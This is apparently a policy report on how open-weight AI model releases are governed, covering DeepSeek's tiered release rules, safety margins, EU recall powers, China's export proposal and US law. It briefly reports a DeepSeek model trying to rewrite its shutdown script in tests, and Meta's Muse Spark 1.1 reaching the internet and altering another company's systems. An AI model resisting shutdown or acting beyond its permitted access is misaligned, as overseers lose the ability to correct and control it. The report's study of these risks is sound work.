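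DeepSeek's document was gone from its website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) based on a copy that others had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek changed its mind about the rules or only about publishing them. Either way, a company can drop its own rules whenever it likes, but it can't take back weights it released under them.

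### DeepSeek's rules step by step

DeepSeek offers its models through its website and programming interface and as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model cleared for hosting under DeepSeek's policy does not automatically qualify for release as open weights. The filters DeepSeek runs on its own servers do not come with the downloaded weights.

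DeepSeek assesses every model in four risk domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (deceiving or persuading people on a large scale), and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. In each domain, DeepSeek considers what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The journalist 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

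DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models that people can use through an interface. The result puts the model in one of three tiers, separately for each domain:

| Tier | Ability in the domain | What DeepSeek needs before it posts the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
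| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome that a developer treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek bases its red lines on a general framework for advanced AI by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The analysis covers where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would let them do.

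*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest press account of the policy, lists the conditions for L2. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and prefer those that still work after release. It must test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages. The ethics committee must give explicit approval.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the test without guardrails applies to every model whose weights DeepSeek might post, whatever its tier. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them. Testing only the hosted version would therefore have greatly understated how often a downloaded copy might do this.

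DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. They come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists its options as pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability. If DeepSeek releases the model, it publishes a model card (a document describing the model) with a summary of the test results and the reasons for the decision.

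### A model with one dangerous strength

An invented model shows how the tiers work. It is weaker than the best open model in three domains but as good as the leading closed models at cyberattacks:

| Domain | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed models | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 90 | 70 | 90 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 50 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
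| Loss of control | 50 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Average | 60 | 62.5 | 82.5 | Not used |

Under the policy, reaching L3 in one domain is enough to trigger the strictest requirements. This is sensible because a model that knows little about chemistry could still help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. A rule based on overall ability would let DeepSeek post the new model's weights after the usual evaluation, because on average the model scores slightly below the strongest open model.

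DeepSeek could approve the hosted version first, with filters that block requests for help with attacks. Before approving the weights, it would have to test the model again with the filters off. If the model helped with 5 of 100 attack tasks with the filters on and 60 with them off, DeepSeek should base its decision about the weights on the 60.

The analysts would next consider who could use these skills, and against whom. If they concluded that a small criminal gang could shut down dozens of hospitals at once, there would be no safety margin and DeepSeek could not post the weights. It could keep hosting the model and reconsider after hospitals had repaired their software. It could also publish a weaker version.

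Removing the dangerous skill would be harder. Moonshot said it had removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before posting the weights, yet the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. DeepSeek would need to repeat the test without guardrails on the altered model, and preferably have someone try to train the skill back into it.

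### Tiers that move when rivals release

The tier boundaries depend on other companies' models, so a model's tier can change even if the model stays the same. If the leading closed models' cyberattack score rose from 90 to 100, the invented model would fall from L3 to L2. If a rival then posted the weights of a model that scored 95, the invented model would fall to L1. DeepSeek could then release it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before.

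This is reasonable because releasing a weaker model probably adds little risk once a stronger one is available to everyone. But it leaves the policy open to the ratchet objection, that a series of small permanent increases in risk can add up to a total nobody would have approved.

The red lines partly answer that objection because they describe outcomes, which do not become more acceptable when a rival releases something dangerous. L2 and L3 models still have to stay clear of them. But L1 leaves a gap, because if any developer posts a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek can release slightly weaker models without checking them against that line. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring a red-line analysis whenever the strongest open model is near or over a red line.

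The comparison also covers only ability, so the tier would not reflect the extra risk from an L1 model that is much cheaper to run than the stronger open model. DeepSeek's usual evaluation might identify that risk.

According to 程, DeepSeek records both the risk that a model adds and its contribution to the cumulative risk. This is better than recording the added risk alone, but it would stop risk from building up across releases only if some total were high enough to block a release. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

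In practice, L2 may matter more than L3. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by several months, so a model that becomes the strongest open one will usually be weaker than the leading closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have been L2 for cyberattacks in October 2026, since it matched a closed model from June but fell short of OpenAI's latest. The rules explicitly require a documented margin only for L3. For L2, much depends on how strictly the committee interprets "unacceptable" risk.

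### What a safety margin should include

A safety margin is useful only if it is larger than the likely error in the risk estimate. Suppose a company's red line is a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack, and its experts estimate the chance at 0.5%, which leaves a margin of a factor of two. If such estimates are often wrong by a factor of three, the true chance could easily be 1.5%.

Running too few tests can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that completes a simulated attack in 10% of attempts has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 attempts without a success. If each attempt cost $42, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs did, the total would be less than $13,000. A large developer can afford that, so it has little excuse for basing an irreversible release on ten attempts.

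The margin for open weights also has to allow for what people will learn to do with the model later. Suppose better tools and training methods increase the harm a model could cause by 50% each year. A model that starts at a fifth of the red line would cross it after about four years. A provider could add safeguards to a hosted model as the potential harm grew, but a developer of open weights has to allow for the increase before release.

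A model's tendencies should count for little in deciding whether to release its weights. A model that can plan an attack but usually refuses to may be fairly safe while it runs only on DeepSeek's servers. However, someone who downloads the weights can retrain it to comply.

DeepSeek's test without guardrails removes the filters around the model. If it leaves the model's trained refusals in place, it is weaker than OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. DeepSeek would get a better estimate of what an attacker could do by testing its L2 and L3 models the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

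DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analyses of L3 models, so outsiders may find it hard to check whether a margin is adequate. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an analysis of how a criminal gang could use the model against hospitals might help such a gang. But DeepSeek could show the full analyses in confidence to reviewers who have no stake in the release, and publish their conclusions.

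DeepSeek has already had some outside scrutiny through an evaluation it commissioned from Concordia AI. But Concordia also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red lines, and Concordia and Z.ai, a rival developer, jointly wrote the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues. If Concordia has overlooked a kind of attack, the red lines, the evaluation and Z.ai's rules could all omit it. A second evaluator with different methods would be more useful than another assessment by Concordia.

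The committee has a similar weakness, because its product and operations members understand the models but their teams benefit from popular releases. 刘 doubts that companies will keep to commitments they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Separating evaluators from release managers should help, but both work for DeepSeek, and no outsider appears to have the power to block a release.

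### What other developers and proposals require

Tse and colleagues start from the same general framework as DeepSeek and look for steps that depend on the developer's control after release. Restricting access, monitoring users or withdrawing the model can work for a hosted service and fail completely for open weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend starting the more demanding reviews at a lower level of ability when a developer intends to post the weights. DeepSeek uses the same tiers for every open-weight release, but the idea could help it decide how large a margin to require.

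Their framework also considers society's resilience, which DeepSeek's three-part red-line analysis does not treat separately, so the answer can change as defences improve. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is less dangerous if hospitals can install repairs within a day. But people can download the weights anywhere, and strong defences in China or the United States do not protect a country with old equipment and few security staff. A developer that counts resilience should look at where it is weakest and consider whether the defences will last as long as the model is useful to attackers.

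DeepSeek's policy is broader in another respect, because it covers loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than offering a closed model does. Concordia's shutdown tests provide a little evidence that it might, since the model misbehaved over three times as often without filters. Trying to rewrite a script in a test falls far short of escaping human control, but it is a good reason to keep loss of control in the evaluation.

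In *Beyond the Binary*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for tiers of access in which a developer must demonstrate safety before releasing a model more openly. DeepSeek's policy requires less of the developer, who can qualify for the easiest tier simply because somebody else has released a stronger model. The think tank's approach deals better with the ratchet, in which one release justifies the next, but it is also more likely to hold back a model that would have added almost no risk.

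Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) introduced a framework for release decisions that the company, known for publishing the Llama models, had promised at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Its thresholds depend on how much a model would help someone carry out specific catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks. The importance of such a threshold is easier to explain than that of one that counts a model as dangerous when it matches a competitor's. But estimating whether a model would make an attack possible is much harder than comparing two test scores, and a developer under pressure can settle a doubtful case in its own favour.

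OpenAI used both methods when deciding whether to release gpt-oss, comparing the model with others and judging it against a fixed threshold. Its worst-case test gave stronger evidence than DeepSeek's policy clearly requires, but the company that wanted to release the model again made the final decision.

None of these approaches makes much use of staging. DeepSeek must consider a staged release for an L2 model but need not carry one out. Because it approves hosting separately from weight release, it could easily host a model for some months before deciding whether to release the weights. In the two-period example, hosting first was better than releasing at once unless the chance that a rival would release an equivalent model exceeded about 58%. A rule could make a period of hosting the default for L2 and L3 models and require the committee to explain any exception. Giving the weights to a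 few partners first is riskier, since one leak would end the trial, as happened with LLaMA.

### After a mistaken release

DeepSeek plans to follow press coverage and research about its released models and to accept reports of problems at a public contact address. It will learn of some misuse this way, but probably not of attacks that someone plans on their own computer. Its policy also calls for licence and usage terms that cover the main harms, but DeepSeek has mostly used the MIT licence, which does not prohibit harmful uses, and a criminal would ignore stricter terms anyway.

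The measures DeepSeek lists for an unacceptable risk are useful mainly before it posts the weights, and Tse and colleagues propose no better measures for afterwards.

The mistake would also weaken DeepSeek's rules for later models. If the committee wrongly approves an L2 model and it becomes the strongest open model at cyberattacks, every later model that is slightly weaker would count as L1 in that domain and receive less scrutiny. Other developers that use the same kind of comparison would relax their checks too.

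A developer cannot recover released weights, but it can keep one mistaken release from leading to others. Once there is good evidence that nobody should have released a model, the developer can remove it from the comparisons it uses to decide on other releases. It could also review the tests that failed to reveal the danger, and suspend decisions on other models that relied on those tests.

### Case-by-case rules and blanket bans

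A developer or government could avoid these judgements by ruling out all open-weight releases. DeepSeek rejects the idea that openness is itself a risk. It argues in its policy that open weights speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves and allow users to keep their data on their own computers. They also reduce dependence on any one provider. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect, and that some research on how models work requires the weights. They would apply the special rules only to models at or near the leading level of ability in dangerous fields, so most developers would be unaffected.

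The joint statement that Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI signed in 2026 gives more weight to the needs of defenders. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in open weights, because people who run downloaded models need chips. But even Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with the open-weight developers, accept that open-weight models can help defenders.

These are strong arguments against banning all open weights. Most open-weight models could not help anyone do serious harm, so banning them would have large downsides and almost no benefit. The arguments are weaker against a ban on only the most dangerous models. A hospital that wants to keep its records private can use a downloaded model that is a year old, and trusted defenders can get early access to a hosted one.

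A narrow ban has the advantage that no one has to estimate a safety margin correctly. Suppose a committee considers ten L3 models, of which two are dangerous. It approves all eight harmless ones but has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each dangerous one, so on average it makes 0.2 mistaken releases. If each harmless release brings 1 unit of benefit, case-by-case review is better than a ban unless a mistaken release does more than 40 units of harm.

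The harm from a mistake may well be below that for a model that mainly helps with fraud, but it could be thousands of times higher for one that could help a novice start a pandemic. A committee would need to be far more reliable than this one to justify any exceptions for the second kind of model. A developer could reasonably keep DeepSeek's case-by-case rule for cyberattacks and manipulation but refuse to post the weights of any model that reaches L3 in biology.

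## Laws on permission before release and recall after it

DeepSeek's release rules bind only DeepSeek, and only for as long as it keeps them, while a law can bind every developer in a country. A law can require government permission before anyone posts the weights, or let the government order a recall afterwards. The European Union has given itself the power to order recalls, but debate in China and the United States is mostly about what should happen before release.

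### The European power of recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This is formally a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Before it asks for a recall, the Commission can test the model, discuss remedies with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.

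The Act defines recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Recall means any measure that aims to get the product back, take it out of service or disable it. A car maker can recall a car because the owner gives it up by returning it, but a person who sends back a file still has a copy.

For a hosted model, an order could work completely, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. An order to Z.ai to recall GLM-5.2, which it posted that same month, would achieve much less:

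| Where the model is | What an order to Z.ai could achieve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own pages and service | Removal, or a block on visitors from the EU | Access through a foreign connection, if Z.ai only blocked EU visitors |
| Large hosting platforms | Probably removal of the obvious copies, if the platforms cooperated | Renamed, compressed and fine-tuned versions |
| Businesses in the EU | Most would probably stop using the model openly | Use that nobody outside the business notices |
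| Private copies | Almost nothing | Nearly all of them |
| Mirrors and torrents abroad | Almost nothing | Nearly all of them |

The second and third rows depend on people the order is not addressed to. Article 93 applies to providers, so it gives the Commission no direct power over a platform that stores someone else's model or a bank that runs one. Z.ai could not easily force them to act either. Meta could send GitHub a copyright notice about LLaMA because it had never licensed the public to share the weights, but Z.ai's MIT licence lets anyone pass GLM-5.2 on. National authorities have a separate power to order dangerous AI systems off the market. They could use it against a company selling a product built on the model, but they would have to find the product first.

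Z.ai is also a Chinese company. The Act requires a foreign provider of a model with "systemic risk" to appoint a representative in the EU, even if the weights are open. That gives the Commission someone to contact, but a developer with no European income or property could probably ignore a fine.

The Commission has a better chance of preventing harm if it acts before the weights are released. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets them, so the Commission could learn of a large model during training and raise concerns then. However, the Act does not make the developer wait for permission to publish.

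### China's October 2026 proposal

Chinese companies made GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and the Kimi K3 models, so a Chinese permission requirement could affect the supply of strong open-weight models more than a European one would. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a proposal to control exports of AI technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented it as a further limit on sending important technology abroad, but Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said most AI technology would remain free to export.

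MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), known as Announcement No. 48, has two parts with different legal force. The first is a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The ministries invited comments on the draft until 15 November, and the announcement did not put the proposed bans and restrictions into force.

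The second part took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue applies, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before it exports any of the listed technologies. It must state the recipient, destination country, purpose and price. The announcement requires registration but not approval. The disclosure requirements are hard to apply to an open release, because a developer that posts weights for everyone cannot name the recipients.

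The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian adds two thresholds, more than 10²⁶ computing operations and ability among the world's top ten, but doesn't explain how the three combine. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size threshold. GLM-5.2 probably has fewer than 1 trillion, so only its computing or ability could make it subject to the restriction. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on data that China classes as "core" and restrict exports of those trained on "important" data, regardless of size.

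The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. The ministries are therefore not trying to recall anything. New open releases would need a licence, but Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's assurance that it would grant such licences automatically, more or less on application. Their article for the state news agency Xinhua also explains how the ministry would treat other ways of supplying a restricted model:

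| How foreign users get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, app or online software | No licence needed |
| A light version on the user's own device | No licence needed |
| A new open release | Automatic licence |
| The Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installation on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary licence |

Yuyuan Tantian also reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) described this as the two companies having "obtained" the rights to do so, which makes registration sound like a permit. Neither company had confirmed the story.

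The proposal would look quite different if it were designed around irreversibility. It requires a company to get an ordinary licence to install a large model for one foreign bank, even though the government knows who the bank is, but automatically grants a licence to give the same model to the whole world. These rules make sense if the aim is to keep control of valuable technology while encouraging open source, one of the ministry's stated goals.

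The ministry's safety concerns appear mainly in its proposals to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and to restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Officials could use the ban to stop the open release of any general model that is good at writing malicious code, but if they applied it only to purpose-built hacking tools, models like Kimi K3.1 Pro would be unaffected.

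China has considered stricter rules. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on closed and open models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two months earlier, Chinese legal experts had suggested three levels of control. Developers would file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or within China.

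Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could certainly stop its companies from posting weights but had so far judged the risk acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies foreign users, investors and goodwill. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's judgment, because the state already watches the internet closely and the best models need millions of dollars of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a likelier trigger. When Webster wrote in August, the best open models were well behind American ones at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, so there is now less reason for calm. The registration system would also make a stricter policy easier to introduce, since companies already have to contact the ministry before they export.

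### American export controls

American export controls generally don't apply to published material. The Commerce Department's regulations exempt most software and technology that the public can get without restriction, including by downloading it.

In January 2025 the department required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each release of a stronger open model would have loosened the controls on closed ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it was rescinding it.

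The exemption for published material is a policy choice that the department can change. Since 2020 its regulations have excluded files that are ready to print a working firearm, like those Defense Distributed made famous, so posting them may require an export licence. The department could also exclude the weights of models that pass a capability threshold in hacking or biology. That would work best on an American developer that has not yet posted its model.

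A US export restriction on model weights would do little about a model that a Chinese company has posted on a server outside the United States, because no one needs to export it from America. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For a foreign open model, the US government could forbid American cloud companies to run it, stop government contractors from using it, or limit foreign access to the chips it needs.

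### Why the voluntary review leaves out open weights

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Few details are public, but the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a new group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed restrictions on open models after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. MacCarthy thinks it went too far by also winning open models an exemption from safety checks.

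Another argument for the exclusion, a technical one, is that a review of the version with safeguards would not cover the stripped version that criminals use. MacCarthy answers that people can fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models too, but a provider can at least ban those customers. A better answer is for reviewers to examine the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before release and as DeepSeek's rules now require.

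The exclusion would have an odd effect on Meta's models. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after putting the model on sale, and it plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the reported exclusion holds, the government would check Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta can still switch off, but not Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta couldn't recall once the weights were published.

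A voluntary review is weaker than a licence. MacCarthy calls this one voluntary in name only, though, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. A foreign developer that doesn't depend on American chips or customers has less to fear from that threat.

### Whether weights are speech

Requiring a licence to publish weights would raise a constitutional problem in the United States. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them later. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system.

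The closest precedents concern encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring a licence to export it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that the government may have more power to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

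Weights are harder to defend on those grounds. Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, but training produces weights, which no one can read as an argument. A developer might fail to show that its weights express anything, as Defense Distributed failed to show with its gun files. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and developers make many deliberate choices about what their models will say. A ban on foreign models could also affect Americans' right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

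Whether model weights count as speech would decide how strong a justification the government needs for requiring a licence to release them. If weights are not speech, a rational connection to public safety would probably be enough. If they are speech but the law regulates only their function, the government would need to show an important interest and avoid burdening much more speech than necessary. A law aimed at the ideas a model expresses would almost certainly be struck down. A licensing law therefore has a better chance of surviving in court if approval depends on measured abilities, such as how much a model helps novices make a pathogen, and not on the political views in its output.

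A law requiring permission before release would also need a fair procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. Any restraint before the court rules must be short and only preserve the existing situation. A similar law for model weights could require developers to submit any model above a published threshold to an agency, which would have 60 days to test it. The developer could then publish the weights unless the agency had asked a judge to stop the release and supplied evidence of the danger.

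Irreversibility helps the government defend those 60 days, as it helped in the cases about the hydrogen bomb article and the gun files. It helps much less when an agency never decides.

### Lawful users and points of control

If a licensing law survives in court and a model fails its review when its weights are already on foreign websites, the main practical objection to banning the model is that only law-abiding people would obey. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that American companies and researchers would lose access to the weights while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

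In an invented example, 10,000 Americans want the banned model, and ten of them intend serious harm. The ban stops 95% of the lawful users but only half of the others, so about 9,490 people lose a useful tool to stop five. That is worthwhile only if each of the five would have done at least about 1,900 times as much harm as the average lawful user loses. The ban would probably fail this test if the harm were petty fraud, but it would pass easily if the model could help someone start a pandemic. Lawful users would also lose little if they could switch to another model that was nearly as good, though the ban would achieve less if the five people it stopped could switch to one that was nearly as dangerous.

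MacCarthy argues that a banned model would not be easy to get. Most people download weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these companies are all subject to American law. A ban would push the model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, where ordinary businesses would not look for it. MacCarthy also points out that governments outlaw child sexual abuse images even though criminals keep sharing them. This is a closer comparison than MacCarthy's other example, gun control, because images, like weights, are easy to copy.

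The TikTok law is a recent precedent for acting through hosts. It forbade American app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. But TikTok would gradually stop working properly without updates and servers, while a downloaded model needs neither from its developer.

A cloud company's control over models depends on what it sells. A company that offers a ready-made service knows which models it runs and can drop one in a day. A company that only rents out chips would have to inspect its customers' files to find a banned model, and could still miss an altered version. Inspection would also expose the data of customers who had done nothing wrong. It would be less intrusive to check the identity of anyone who rents 20 or more data-centre chips at once, but this would miss people whose model fits on a desktop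 computer.

Large businesses are the easiest to control because they have auditors, insurers and regulators, but they are the least likely to use a model for a serious attack. Their compliance matters mostly for preventing accidents, such as a faulty model damaging the systems of companies that rely on it.

MacCarthy accepts that the real gap is abroad, where servers, companies and customers are outside American jurisdiction, and proposes closing it through an agreement with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two countries already cooperate against online scam centres and networks that share child abuse images. MacCarthy would also make safety review a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States. A Chinese developer that wanted American cloud companies to offer its next model would then have a reason to submit it for review before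 posting the weights, while the release can still be prevented. A developer that expected no American income could still publish the weights without a review.
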